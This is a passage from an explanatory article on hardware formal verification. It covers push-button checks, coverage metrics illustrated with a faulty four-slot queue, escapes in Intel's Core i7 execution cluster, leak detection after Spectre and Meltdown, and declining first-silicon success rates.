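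The table can be difficult to write. Sergio Marchese of the toolmaker OneSpin says in a talk abstract published by Tessolve that the largest chips need tables with hundreds of thousands of entries, which nobody can write by hand. *Using Formal Verification to Exhaustively Verify SoC Assemblies*, by Ranerup and Handover, credits the success at ST-Ericsson partly to generating the properties automatically, which was possible because much of the design followed regular patterns. Failures also take work to interpret. *ConnChecker* (Do, Nguyen and Luu, 2026) still describes finding the cause of a connectivity counterexample as manual and time-consuming.

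#### Detecting unreachable code

Many projects require simulation to execute every line of a design before manufacture. When no test runs a line, an engineer has to find out whether the tests are too weak or the line can't run at all. Aggarwal and colleagues cite an Nvidia project on which engineers spent 270 person-weeks deciding which of these gaps they could excuse, and another 180 writing the missing tests.

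For each line it checks, an unreachable-code app generates a property stating that the condition for executing the line never occurs. If the tool proves the property, no test can reach the line, and the engineer can excuse it or delete it. A counterexample is a run that reaches the line, which the engineer can turn into a test. An inconclusive result doesn't show whether the line is reachable. A constraint that forbids legal inputs can make reachable code look unreachable.

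#### Automatically extracted properties

Some properties follow from the way engineers wrote the code. For example, a state machine may use a "one-hot" register, which has one bit per state, and exactly one bit should be set at any time. An app that detects this pattern can generate that property. Siemens also lists apps that check for deadlock and for unsafe effects of unknown values, which can arise when a memory element has no defined starting value.

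These properties apply to almost any design, so they capture little of what a particular design is meant to do. A packet processor could satisfy all of them and still send every packet to the wrong place. Aggarwal and colleagues think that simple properties about a few internal signals are useful for finding bugs but can't replace simulation.

### An end-to-end proof

An end-to-end proof shows that a block's outputs are correct for every input. For the packet-rewriting block, this includes proving that the output contains the expected data, and someone has to write a reference model that predicts that data. Aggarwal and colleagues report that assertions like the one-line handshake rule make up less than 5% of the code for such a check.

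The engineers also had to simplify the design to make the search practical. One memory in this block has 16 rows of 128 bits, or 2,048 bits. With the whole memory included, the tool failed to complete even one tick in 20 minutes. The engineers replaced the memory with a model that keeps only one bit from each row, 16 bits in all, and the tool then reached 30 ticks in the same time. The solver can choose which of the 128 positions the model keeps when it looks for a violation, so a proof covers all of them.

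Singhal's tag allocator, which hands out tags from a list of 256, shows how engineers justify this kind of replacement. The unit around it reads and writes memory, and uses the tags to match each response to its request.

The simpler model follows only tag 79 and has two states, one where the allocator has the tag and one where it doesn't. Handing out the tag moves the model from the first state to the second, and returning the tag moves it back. With this model, the tool can reach an empty list within a few ticks instead of 256.

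Five rules connect the model to the rest of the unit. Each serves as a constraint in one proof and as a property in the other:

| Rule | Proof about the rest of the unit | Proof about the real allocator |
|---|---|---|
| One tick after a request, the allocator grants a tag or reports an empty list | Constraint | Property |
| While the allocator has tag 79, it does not report an empty list | Constraint | Property |
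| While tag 79 is out, the allocator does not grant it again | Constraint | Property |
| While the allocator has tag 79, the unit does not return it | Property | Constraint |
| While tag 79 is out, the unit eventually returns it | Property | Constraint |

In the proof about the rest of the unit, the tool assumes the first three rules and checks that the unit obeys the last two, along with anything else the engineer wants to prove. The expert then has to justify the replacement by assuming the last two rules and proving the first three for the real allocator. This second search may still have to go deep, but it involves only one small block. Each proof assumes rules that the other one checks, so a team that completes only one is left with an unproven assumption.

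A proof about tag 79 also doesn't apply to tag 80 unless the design treats all tags alike. The expert can confirm that it does, or leave the tag number unspecified so that the solver covers every tag, as Aggarwal and colleagues did with the bit position. A tool can run both proofs automatically, but a person noticed that one tag would be enough and chose rules that the real allocator obeys.

### What made a task fit for packaging

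The tasks that vendors turned into push-button checks share five features. One is that the specification takes little or no extra work to produce. Equivalence checking uses the previous version of the design as the specification, unreachable-code detection uses the code itself, and connectivity checking uses a table that the team needs anyway. The user doesn't have to translate an intention into logic, which is the step that had always required expertise.

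Formal tools also work from a complete, machine-readable description of the design. The RTL code defines every memory element and what determines its next value. A connectivity app can therefore discard most of a chip after establishing from the code that the discarded parts do not affect the connection being checked.

A non-expert can't inspect a proof, so the engine has to be sound, meaning that it never reports a proof when a violation is possible. Researchers test this in an annual or biennial competition for hardware model checkers. Since 2024 its organisers have required tools in the main gate-level category to submit a certificate with each answer, and an independent program checks the certificate. *Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition* (Froleyks, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that checking the winner's certificates added 34% to its total running time.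 *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025* (Preiner, Froleyks and Biere, 2025) reports that the independent programs rejected 9 of 992 certificates for proofs in that year's gate-level categories. An answer with a faulty certificate may still be correct, but nobody should rely on that proof. Seufert and Scholl know of no dedicated equivalence checker before theirs that produced certificates, so users of equivalence checking, the most successful push-button check, have mostly had to trust the tool.

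A reported failure requires less trust in the tool because it comes with a counterexample. An engineer who knows nothing about SAT solvers can run the counterexample in a simulator and watch the design go wrong. Simulation also exposes the tool's errors. In the same 2025 categories, it rejected 23 of 833 submitted counterexamples.

Finally, the tool has to report "inconclusive" when it can't finish. In 2025, after the organisers had removed the easiest gate-level problems, the competing tools together left 86 of the remaining 594 unsolved within an hour each. A tool that reported these as passes would look more convenient but would be dangerous to a user who couldn't tell.

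An end-to-end proof uses the same machine-readable design and engines as a push-button check, and it also produces replayable counterexamples and reports when a search is inconclusive. Unlike with a push-button check, someone has to write its specification, and on large blocks its searches often remain inconclusive until an expert simplifies the problem. Better engines reduce the need for simplification, but not the need to write a specification.

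## What do coverage metrics measure, and what do they leave out?

Whoever writes a specification also has to judge when the checks against it are sufficient. Chip engineers base much of that judgement on coverage metrics, which they first developed for simulation. As Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues explain in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine*, engineers list every interesting scenario they can think of, then run random inputs, often weighted towards particular cases, until the simulation has hit as many of those scenarios as possible. They hope the same inputs will also hit most of the interesting scenarios nobody thought of.

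This works only if the inputs stay random. If an engineer hand-picks an input to hit the last scenario on the list, the list is complete, but nothing around that scenario has been tested. Kaivola and colleagues warn against doing this. They still call the method very powerful in practice, but coverage usually becomes extremely hard to increase at some point well below 100%.

*A Coverage-Driven Formal Methodology for Verification Sign-off*, by Li, Chen and colleagues, explains why their team at Intel uses several coverage metrics even though formal verification considers every permitted input. Constraints can exclude legal inputs by accident, some proofs remain bounded, and the properties may leave parts of the design unchecked. Each gap has its own metrics.

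### A queue with one fault

A hardware queue stores words that one block has sent and another has not yet taken, and delivers the oldest first. The queue in this example has four slots, numbered 0 to 3. A write pointer marks the next slot to fill and a read pointer marks the next slot to deliver. Both go back to 0 after 3. A counter holds the number of waiting words, so the queue is full when the count is four and empty when it is zero. On each tick the queue receives a write command, a read command or neither. Three lines of code do most of the work:

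```
if (write)           memory[write_ptr] <= data_in;
if (write && !full)  begin write_ptr <= write_ptr + 1; count <= count + 1; end
if (read && !empty)  begin read_ptr <= read_ptr + 1;   count <= count - 1; end
```

The first line should also require that the queue is not full. When a fifth word arrives at a full queue, the pointers and the counter correctly stay the same, but the memory stores the word anyway. The write pointer has wrapped around to the slot with the oldest word, so the fifth word replaces the first. The next four reads deliver words 5, 2, 3 and 4.

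Code coverage is the share of the code that the tests have executed, counted in lines, branches or conditions. A test that writes one word and then reads it executes all three lines, so line coverage reaches 100% after two ticks, even though the queue has never been full. It would reach 100% even if nobody checked the output. Low code coverage is more informative, because a line that no test has executed is certainly untested.

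*How to Avoid the Pitfalls of Mixing Formal and Simulation Coverage*, by Eslinger, Hupcey and Tusinschi, gives a similar example from Siemens. A state machine must not stay in one of its states for more than three ticks, but the property they wrote checked only that two outputs were never active together. The property passed in both simulation and formal verification, with 100% code coverage in each, even though the machine could still break the three-tick limit.

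Engineers write a list of scenarios, and functional coverage is the share of them that the tests have hit. For the queue, the list might include "the queue becomes full" and "the queue becomes empty again after being full". If nobody thinks to add "a write arrives while the queue is full", the score can reach 100% even if no test has tried it. If that scenario is on the list, the score goes up when a random test hits it, even if nothing checks the words that come out afterwards.

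### Constraints that exclude legal inputs

Suppose the engineer now uses a formal tool and adds a constraint that no write arrives while the queue is full. This is reasonable if the sending block always checks for a full queue first. If it doesn't, the engineer has over-constrained the design, meaning the constraint excludes inputs the real chip can produce. The tool will then prove that the queue always delivers every word in the right order, even though the fault is still in the code.

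The engineer may even have written a property requiring that a write to a full queue leave the oldest word unchanged. The constraint rules out such writes, so the property passes vacuously.

Tools can detect many vacuous passes automatically. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) describes the usual check, which replaces part of the property and runs the tool again. For the queue, the tool would replace "the oldest word stays unchanged" with a statement that is always false. If the property still passes, the replaced part had no effect on the original result.

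Researchers at IBM reported in 1997 that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first formal runs on a new hardware design, and that vacuous passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the assumed environment (quoted in Gurfinkel and Chechik). The 20% figure covers only first runs, so it doesn't show how many vacuous passes remained at sign-off. But it does mean that a pass in a first run is weak evidence until someone has checked it for vacuity.

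IBM's method replaced only one part of each property. In *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, Purandare and Somenzi replaced each elementary part in turn and found problems that IBM's method missed. For example, IBM's method reported nothing on a floating-point multiplier, but one of the circuit's properties still passed after 20 of 24 replacements. By examining these 20, they found that the set-up left an input unassigned, that an overflow could corrupt the exponent, and that they could make the property stronger. The extra checks took little time but occasionally produced noise, such as a suggestion to rewrite a property in an equivalent form.

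A property can pass this test and still be exercised very little, because the test only requires the situation it describes to arise once. Formal tools can produce an example run where that situation arises, but Li and colleagues found that the run often shows a less interesting case. One of their properties concerned what happens when several trigger signals are active and at least one has the highest priority. For this property, they listed the cases themselves, from one highest-priority trigger up to the maximum number, and had the tool reach each one.

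Reachability coverage checks the constraints more directly. The tool searches for unreachable code first without the constraints and then with them, to find the lines that the constraints make unreachable. *Coverage Models for Formal Verification* (Feng, Chen and Muchandikar) describes a counter that could never increase because a command in the tool's set-up file held its enabling signal at zero. No simulation or other formal set-up had checked that assumption.

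Constraints can also over-constrain a design in combination. Ranjan, Weber and Hanna, in *On Verification Coverage Metrics in Formal Verification and Speeding Verification Closure*, analysed a design that connects a chip's blocks and keeps their stored data consistent. Its 506 constraints made 77 additional statements unreachable. The engineers could explain most of these. For one of the others, the tool identified three constraints that together forced two parts of a transaction to always arrive in the same order. The real design allowed either order, and no property had been tested on the excluded one.

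Line reachability coverage would not reveal the over-constraint in the queue. All three lines can still run with the constraint in force, because the first line runs on every write to a queue that isn't full. The over-constraint appears only if someone has listed "a write arrives while the queue is full" as a scenario, which the tool would then report as unreachable. Li and colleagues likewise found some complex over-constraints that only functional coverage exposed.

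Another safeguard is to check the constraints during simulation of the larger design, as IBM did on POWER7. Kaivola and colleagues automatically translated all their external assumptions into simulation checks, and corrected many of the assumptions as a result. For the queue, such a check would raise an alarm only if the sending block wrote to a full queue during a simulation run.

### Logic that no property depends on

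The engineer removes the constraint and proves that the queue is never full and empty at once and that its count never exceeds four. Both properties hold even though the queue is faulty.

A property's cone of influence is all the logic that could affect it. The tool finds the cone by tracing connections backwards from the signals in the property. In the queue, the count depends only on the read and write commands and its own previous value, so the cone of both properties contains the counter but not the pointers or the stored data. If each word has eight bits, the queue has 39 one-bit memory elements, of which 32 hold words, four hold the pointers and three hold the count. The properties cover three of the 39, or about 8%, and the fault affects the other 92%.

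Engineers can compute this metric quickly even for large designs, and it reveals gaps that people miss. Feng and colleagues applied it to a formal project with 5,423 assertions, which its team had declared a success, and found that 1,375 of the design's 7,607 registers (18%) were outside every assertion's cone. In the design with 506 constraints, Ranjan and colleagues found that 12% of the statements were outside every cone. Nearly 10,000 of the 38,633 statements were in the cones of five properties or fewer, and almost all of those statements handled the flow of data. As with the queue, the engineers had written more properties about control than about data.

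Logic inside a cone may still be irrelevant to the proof. The proof core is the part of the cone that the tool used in its proof. To prove that the queue is never full and empty at once, the tool needs only the fact that no number is both four and zero. The proof would still work if the counter took arbitrary values, so the counter is in the cone but not in the core. The other property, that the count never exceeds four, depends on how the counter changes. Proof cores take longer to compute than cones, and according to Feng and colleagues, different tools may find different cores.

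The engineer sees that nothing checks the stored data and adds a property that every word read from the queue was once written to it. The tool can check this for an arbitrary value by requiring that no read returns the value unless it was written earlier. The cone now includes all 39 memory elements. The proof core does too, because the tool has to show that a read never fetches an unfilled slot. Both metrics are therefore at 100%, but the property passes with the fault still in the design, because the fifth word, which comes out in place of the first, was also written to the queue.

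The pressure to reach 100% coverage can also lead engineers to write properties that are worse than weak ones because they aren't connected to any requirement. Eslinger and colleagues describe an engineer who closes the last gap in a coverage report with a property that merely restates the uncovered line of code. They recommend starting instead from a requirement in the test plan whose proof depends on that line.

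### Planting faults to test the properties

Mutation coverage measures whether the properties would fail if the design were wrong. The tool plants a fault by changing the design at one point, then checks the properties again. The metric is the share of planted faults that cause at least one property to fail.

Suppose the tool deletes the instruction that advances the queue's read pointer. Every read now returns slot 0, so someone who writes A and B and then reads twice gets A both times. The count still never exceeds four, the queue is never full and empty at once, and every word read was once written, so all three properties pass even though the read pointer is in the proof core. The engineer can see from the surviving fault that no property checks the order of the words. That gap let the original fault through, though mutation analysis has not located the original fault itself.

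In *The Importance of Complete Signoff Methodology for Formal Verification*, Parmar, Singleton and Jacob applied this method to a branch prediction unit that another team had already signed off. The unit predicts the path a program will take so that the processor can start on it early. The first team had relied on the designers' review of 141 properties. Parmar and colleagues found 13% of the design outside every cone of influence, and mutation analysis added another 17%. The properties missed 30% of 2,150 planted faults. Eight new properties closed the gaps. Parmar and colleagues work for Synopsys, which sells the mutation tool they used, so they had a reason to choose a case where it did well.

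The method is slow because every planted fault requires new proofs. Busch reports in *An Efficient Methodology for Mutation-Coverage-Collection of Formal-Property-Checking* that at the chip maker Infineon, an analysis with tens of thousands of faults and several hundred properties takes between days and a few weeks, even after much work to speed it up. *Proof-based coverage metrics for formal verification* (2017) proposes identifying a minimal set of design elements needed for a proof, which takes substantially less computation. But this can miss gaps in the properties. In the queue, the proof that every word was once written needs the read pointer, so such a metric would count the pointer as covered even though no property fails when the pointer stops moving.

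Mutation coverage tests the properties only against the kinds of change the tool can make, and the tool can only change code that exists.

### How many ticks are enough

The engineer now writes the missing property, which requires words to come out in the order the queue accepted them. The queue accepts a word only if it isn't full when the word arrives. To express the property, the engineer writes a small reference queue and requires both queues to deliver the same words. The tool returns a counterexample with five writes and one read, in which the read delivers the fifth word instead of the first.

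This counterexample takes six ticks, and no shorter one exists. If the tool had stopped after five, it would have reported a bounded proof with no violation. Five might have seemed a sensible bound, since four writes fill the queue and one more tick is enough to read from it.

The depth of a bounded proof is therefore hard to interpret until someone works out the depth the design requires. Kim, Park and colleagues explain in *Sign-off with Bounded Formal Verification Proofs* how engineers at Samsung and Oski did this for the switch that connects the cores of a Sun processor to its shared cache. The switch could store 18 waiting requests for each destination. The first request took four ticks to reach the output and the other 17 took one tick each, for a total of 21. Longer requests and pauses raised this to 23, and the engineers added one tick for safety, bringing the required depth to 24.

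They estimated that the tool would need 991 days to reach 24 ticks, so they simplified the design in a way that kept the proof valid. Nine ticks were then enough, and the tool finished in 149 seconds.

Relying on code coverage could have led the engineers to stop earlier. On the original switch, every signal had changed value in both directions within 21 ticks, three fewer than the engineers wanted. In a second case study, a network connecting blocks on a chip, code coverage reached 100% at 20 ticks, but the deepest scenario on the engineers' list needed 29. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that many steps in their method are subjective. In one project, they had to work out the required depth again after a simulation run exposed a condition they had overlooked.

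Ranjan and colleagues offer a metric that combines proof depth with the cone of influence. In their sample result, a proof covers 137 ticks and the property's cone contains 1,200 coverage items, such as statements and branches. Fifty-five of these are unreachable. The tool can reach 865 of the remaining 1,145 within 137 ticks, so coverage is 76%. Without this metric, 137 ticks might have looked deep enough, but another 230 items become reachable only later, the last of them at tick 191.

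On the branch prediction unit, the first team had settled on 15 ticks after studying the design with its designers. More than 80% of its properties had only bounded proofs. When Parmar and colleagues searched further, 33 of the 141 properties failed between ticks 16 and 20. The failures came from four bugs, all of which caused wrong predictions. (Parmar and colleagues state in one place that over-constraints had also hidden bugs, and in another that there were no over-constraints, so the case is evidence only about depth and weak properties.)

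### How companies combine the metrics

Because each metric misses something different, companies require several before sign-off. Li and colleagues at Intel use four criteria:

1. The tool has reached every scenario on the functional coverage list, and no property fails in any of those runs.
2. All code is reachable under the constraints and lies in some property's cone of influence, apart from exceptions such as code that can never run.
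3. Every property has either a full proof or a bounded proof of sufficient depth.
4. The constraints do not conflict with one another.

If a property fails or its bound is too shallow, the coverage score for the related scenarios drops to zero. The engineers also review proof cores, but they don't require 100% proof-core coverage because bounded proofs make it hard to reach. The criteria do not include mutation coverage. The faulty queue could therefore meet all four criteria with only the first three properties if the verification plan left out word order.

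Google's sign-off method would probably expose that gap. Chang and Hsu, in *Formal Sign-off Methodology for IP Blocks*, describe five analyses, which cover over-constraints, cones of influence, proof cores, planted faults (mutation analysis) and the depth of bounded proofs. Mutation analysis uses so much computing time that Google's engineers run it only at major milestones. Infineon makes mutation coverage its main criterion. Busch reports that the company requires its properties to detect every planted fault in reachable, non-redundant code. It accepts an exception only after someone has analysed its risk.

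There is some evidence that closing gaps in coverage finds bugs. Li and colleagues found 32 bugs in one Intel block, about 80% of them by proving the properties they had first written and the rest while closing coverage gaps, which exposed over-constraints and missing properties. At Google, Chang and Hsu found two bugs in a bus controller on the first day of formal verification, and two more after coverage analysis led them to add properties and correct constraints. They nevertheless write that a formally proven design needs no lengthy coverage phase, which fits poorly with their own results. Each team chose the single block it described, and neither reported how many bugs remained.

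Engineers disagree about how far to combine the results into one number. Li and colleagues wanted a single score for formal verification and simulation so that managers could follow progress in familiar terms. Eslinger and colleagues warn that merging code coverage from the two methods can hide gaps in both. For the queue, a simulation could cover all three lines without ever examining the output, while the formal tool proves only that the count never exceeds four. A merged report would show every line as covered and every property as proven, although nobody had checked any of the stored words. Eslinger and colleagues advise closing the gaps in each method separately. They consider merging safe when the test plan has assigned each part of the design to one method in advance, as Intel's plan did for each group of requirements.

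### The requirement nobody wrote

The engineer repairs the queue by adding "not full" to its first line. The ordering property now holds for all time, and when the tool freezes the read pointer, the property fails as it should. Suppose the engineer then removes every remaining gap, so that each metric in this section is 100%.

When a fifth word arrives at the repaired queue, the queue discards it and the sender continues as if it had been stored. The ordering property permits this because it applies only to words the queue has accepted. Whether this behaviour is acceptable depends on what the queue is for. ZipCPU's *Getting the basic FIFO right* (2017) says a queue should report whether it has ever overflowed and lost a word. YosysHQ's *Getting started*, a guide to an open-source formal tool, uses a queue that deliberately overwrites its oldest word and moves the read pointer forward, so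 the remaining words still come out in order. Such a queue might work well for a block that needs only the latest measurements, but a block that sends commands may need a signal when one is lost.

If the sender does need to know, the queue lacks a signal to tell it. No coverage metric can detect this omission. Because the signal doesn't exist, it has no code for tests to miss, no register that could lie outside a cone of influence, and nothing for mutation analysis to change. Functional coverage would reveal the omission only if someone had listed the notification as a scenario, and that person would already have known about the requirement. Busch makes the general point that structural coverage refers to the code and doesn't measure whether the specification is correct and complete.

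Coverage can lead engineers to a forgotten requirement when a designer has already written code for it. Li and colleagues found some of the late bugs at Intel this way, after gaps in coverage pointed them to requirements missing from their plan. Earlier, formal verification had also led the team to clarify 78 of the block's 104 written requirements, because a tool finds every case in which a property is ambiguous or incomplete. But each of these discoveries started from something already in the code or the specification.

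Full coverage therefore shows that, under the stated constraints and to the depth of any bounded proofs, the existing code satisfies the written properties, and the properties are strict enough to detect the kinds of fault the tool planted. The chip may still lack something its users need.

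## Which faults escaped verified chips, and why?

Engineers call a fault an escape if verification missed it and someone found it later, in the manufactured chip or in use. A 2009 Intel study by Kaivola and colleagues lists the escapes and their causes for one large part of the Core i7 processor, and describes how the team replaced most simulation of that part with proof.

### Intel's Core i7 execution cluster

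Intel divides a processor core into a few large blocks called clusters. One breaks a program's instructions into simpler steps called microinstructions, and another schedules them. The execution cluster does the calculations, and the memory cluster handles access to memory. The Core i7's execution cluster had more than 2,700 distinct microinstructions.

Intel had formally verified floating-point circuits for years, usually on top of full simulation. Kaivola and colleagues explain why formal verification seemed to add little. Diligent simulation finds most of the bugs and gets most of the credit, and the remaining bugs are in extreme corner cases that only a very thorough formal effort reaches. Proving part of a block correct also saves little simulation, because random tests still have to exercise the whole block to have a chance of hitting scenarios nobody listed.

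Encouraged by earlier results, Intel made proof the main method for verifying this cluster during the Core i7 project. The team dropped coverage-driven testing. It still used simulation for early checks of basic functions, for some stress testing and as a stopgap where proofs were late. Five to eight people worked on the proofs at any time, about twenty person-years in total. The proof team was similar in size to a simulation team for a cluster, or slightly larger.

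Their main technique was symbolic simulation. An ordinary simulator feeds each input a 0 or a 1, while a symbolic simulator can feed it a name, such as a or b, that stands for either value. An AND gate with inputs a and 1 outputs a, and one with inputs a and b outputs the formula "a and b". A single run produces a formula for each output bit, and the tool checks that formula against the specification for all input values at once.

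### Five bugs the proofs missed

Three bugs reached silicon, and Intel had to fix them before production. Simulation tests of the full chip design caught two more before manufacture. Kaivola and colleagues attribute three of the five to an incorrect specification and two to unfinished work.

One of the specification errors let a bug reach silicon. The bug involved a shortcut that passes a 64-bit result directly to an operation that stores a floating-point number. When the data represented negative infinity, the cluster signalled an event incorrectly. The proof still passed because the specification treated the condition for this signal as a "don't-care", meaning that any value counted as correct.

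In another bug that reached silicon, the processor reported a general protection fault instead of a stack fault for certain loads that crossed a limit on valid addresses. The execution cluster correctly followed the protocol it shared with the memory cluster, but the protocol produced the wrong result.

The remaining specification error affected a flag that reports a loss of precision. The cluster raised the flag for some results that were exact. Intel had intended to change this behaviour, which came from an earlier processor, but the design and the formal specification both reused material from that project, and neither included the change. The proof passed because the design matched the specification. Full-chip testing caught the bug.

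The two bugs from unfinished work were in logic that the team had not yet verified. The core can run two program threads at once, and each thread has a bit that records whether it is in 64-bit mode. If both threads broadcast this bit at the same moment, the cluster stored one thread's value for both. This bug reached silicon because the first chips were made before the team had verified the logic. The other bug corrupted the result of a floating-point comparison if certain stored constants had been read just before it. Full-chip testing found this bug before the team had completed the relevant proof.

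None of the five bugs came from an incorrect proof, and in that narrow sense Kaivola and colleagues are right to conclude that no bug escaped because of a failure in their methodology. But people also had to write the specifications and finish the proofs on time, and the paper lists timely results among the conditions for replacing simulation. Kaivola and colleagues think that automatically comparing their specifications with the reference model used in simulation would probably have exposed at least two of the three specification errors.

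Mutation coverage might have exposed the don't-care, because the proof would still have passed with a fault planted in that signal. It would not have helped with the precision flag, where the design and the specification shared the same error. A planted fault would have made the two differ, and the proof would have failed as it should, without revealing the shared error.

The execution cluster still had the fewest escapes to silicon of any cluster in the processor. This is encouraging, but the comparison was not controlled. The clusters do different jobs, and symbolic simulation works particularly well on self-contained calculation circuits like those in the execution cluster. The team could also reuse code and proof strategies from several earlier processors. The study gives no escape counts for the other clusters, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

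All three silicon bugs surfaced before production partly because a real chip runs much faster than a simulation. Full-chip simulation of the Core i7 ran at two or three clock ticks per second, while the finished processor ran at 2.66 billion. One real chip could run everything Intel's server farm simulated before manufacture in a few minutes at most. Intel typically spends nine to twelve months testing and correcting a processor after the first chips arrive.

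### Turning assumptions into checkers

Each proof about a microinstruction relied on constraints. Some described the inside of the execution cluster, and the team proved these by induction, using a statement with roughly 800 parts. Others described how the rest of the processor would behave, and a proof about the cluster could not establish those.

The team therefore turned every external constraint into a check that ran in the full-chip simulations Intel needed anyway. Kaivola and colleagues call this "extremely useful" for finding assumptions that were wrong or too restrictive.

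An alarm can also reveal a fault outside the cluster, such as one in microcode, the built-in programs that carry out complex instructions. Some of the proofs assumed that no operation would read a register while an earlier operation was still updating it. Whether this holds depends on scheduling and on microcode. If microcode doesn't wait long enough between two operations, the checker can reveal the mistake.

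Intel first did this by hand on the Pentium 4 and later automated it. None of the five Core i7 misses came from a false constraint. The checkers may partly explain that, but they can't detect errors in the specification, which caused three of the five misses.

### Spectre and Meltdown

In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks on processors that let a malicious program infer data it has no permission to read. Both exploit the way processors save time by starting work before determining whether it is needed or allowed. If the work turns out to be unneeded or forbidden, the processor discards the results.

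*Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (Bar Kama and Kaivola, 2021) explains why ordinary functional verification would not catch this kind of leak. The secret data briefly influences the processor's internal activity, but the processor discards the results before any program can see them, so its behavior is correct by the usual definition. The attacker measures side effects, especially timing. For example, the discarded work may have left data in the processor's fast local memory, so a later read of that data takes less time. The attacker can deduce the secret with high probability from many such measurements.

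Meltdown also exploited a don't-care. It begins with a load, an operation that reads from memory, at an address the program is not allowed to access. According to Bar Kama and Kaivola, the specification for a load is likely to require the correct value from memory if the access is legal and to leave the result undefined if it is not. Almost any real design would fail a stricter specification, because a load can fail for many reasons and often the data never arrives. But leaving the result undefined also allows a processor to briefly pass the secret data to the next operation.

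A proof of functional correctness would therefore have succeeded even for a processor vulnerable to Meltdown. As with the queue's missing overflow signal, verification could not catch the flaw until someone stated the requirement, here that discarded work must not reveal secrets.

### Searching for leaks with the same proofs

After the attacks, Bar Kama and Kaivola looked for leaks in the execution cluster of a later Intel Core processor. The property they wanted was hard to state because the cluster has no information about which data is secret, and the same wires carry secret and ordinary data at different times. They therefore treated everything except an operation's own inputs as secret, and required each operation's result to depend only on those inputs.

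For most operations, this follows from the functional proofs. If the specification defines every bit of the result from the inputs and the design matches it, no other data can affect the result. The risk is in operations whose results are partly undefined. Suppose a 16-bit circuit processes a full 16-bit number and then performs an operation that needs only eight bits. To save power, the circuit switches off the clock to the upper half of its registers during the second operation. The upper half of the earlier number stays there, and the circuit may output it as the undefined upper half of the new result.

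The names in symbolic simulation made these leaks easy to detect because each one identifies the signal and tick where a value entered the simulation. Bar Kama and Kaivola had the tool list the names in each result's formula. The tool flagged a result if the list contained anything other than the operation's own inputs, or if part of the result had an unknown origin. It could therefore check an operation even if nobody had specified what its undefined bits should contain. An engineer then checked whether the real circuit could produce each flagged result, because the simulation also allowed some impossible starting states.

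The check was useful only with the power-saving features switched on. Intel's engineers turn these features off early in a project to simplify the proofs. The model then overwrites old data on every clock tick, so leaks of this kind cannot occur in it even if they can occur in the finished chip.

The cluster had about 5,000 operations, and the check was relevant to about 2,000 of them. Of these 2,000, 10.6% had partly or fully undefined results. The check cleared most of those, leaving about 44 operations (2.2% of the 2,000) with unexpected data in their results. Bar Kama and Kaivola found the first real potential leak in less than a month. After about two months, they had identified several previously unknown ways in which data could leak and had reproduced the bugs in ordinary simulation. None of the bugs had caused a functional failure, because no check examined the undefined bits.

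Intel dealt with the leaks before releasing the processor. One possible repair is to define the result, for example by requiring the unused bits to be zero, so that the ordinary proofs can check it too. The search covered only the execution cluster's main outputs, not the shortcuts that pass results directly between operations. It also didn't test for Meltdown as a whole, since the parts of the processor most responsible for that attack are outside the cluster.

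This work shows that engineers can extend an existing set of proofs quickly once they know what to check. The infrastructure for symbolic simulation was about twenty years old, and adding the new check took two months. But Intel's engineers added it only after outsiders had shown why it mattered.

### Fewer chips succeed the first time

The Core i7 study counts escapes from one cluster. The closest long-running measure for the whole industry is first-silicon success, the share of projects that need no re-spin. The figures come from the same Siemens surveys that tracked the adoption of formal verification.

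| Survey year | First-silicon success | Source of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2020, except 2018 | 30–33% | Industry lists |
| 2018 | 26% | Industry lists |
| 2022 | 24% | Industry lists |
| 2024 | 14.4% | Sample provider |
| 2026 | 5% | Sample provider |

The figures up to 2020 are from Siemens' *Redefining Static and Formal Verification*, and the 2022 figure is from *Part 12*, Siemens' post on that year's survey. Siemens changed how it recruited respondents in 2024, so it is risky to compare the last two rows with the earlier ones. The new recruitment method is also uncertain. In its original report on the 2024 survey, Siemens described a sample drawn from several purchased industry lists, but in a later paper on methods, it said that it used a sample provider. The later paper is probably more reliable on this point because it was written to explain the change.

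The new recruitment method can't explain the whole decline. The rate had already fallen to 24% in 2022, under the old method, and it fell again between 2024 and 2026, when the method stayed the same. Chance is also unlikely to explain the latest fall. If all 320 custom-chip respondents in 2026 answered the question, 5% is about 16 people, and random variation in a sample of that size would typically shift the result by only one or two percentage points.

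A change in who responded could matter more. Siemens' *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* notes increased participation from people working on processors and AI accelerators. If these chips are harder to get right than the average chip, the overall success rate could fall even if no type of project became less successful.

The decline in first-silicon success has other explanations too. Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* reports that the decline is especially sharp among carmakers, cloud companies and consumer brands that used to buy chips and now design their own. Many of them underestimate how much verification a chip needs. In Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, Matt Graham of the toolmaker Cadence describes companies that have gone from one chip every 18 months to four or five a year without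 hiring enough people. Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys adds that some large chip makers plan for as many as four re-spins. For those companies, a second version does not necessarily mean that verification failed.

Planned re-spins can't explain a similar trend in field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose logic engineers can configure after manufacture. Engineers can correct an FPGA design without making new masks, so the survey instead records whether serious bugs reached production. Siemens' *Conclusion* (2017) reports that 22% of FPGA projects kept such bugs out of production in 2016, and Siemens puts the 2024 figure at 13%. The change in recruitment also affects this comparison, but Siemens reports that FPGA escapes rose again in 2026.

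### Did formal verification fail?

Harry Foster, who leads the Siemens study, thinks failures increasingly arise where separately verified parts meet. Siemens describes a product in which each block is correct, the formal properties pass and coverage is complete, but the hardware, firmware and power controls interact in a way that nobody checked. The firmware and security problems behind some re-spins fit this view.

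The Core i7 bug that produced the wrong type of memory fault is a small example, because the execution cluster followed a protocol that was itself wrong. Such failures are not new. That processor dates from a period when about 30% of projects succeeded with their first silicon, so Foster's explanation holds only if these failures have since become more common or more serious. The survey doesn't establish this, and Siemens says it doesn't show that any single factor is the cause. Siemens also has a commercial interest in finding that companies need new methods.

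Another explanation may be that formal verification works less well than its supporters believe. Its use grew while first-silicon success fell, and Siemens itself says it is fair to ask whether verification methods deliver what teams need. Logic errors remain a major cause of re-spins. In 2022, Siemens found that design errors were the leading cause of these logic flaws and that the situation was getting worse.

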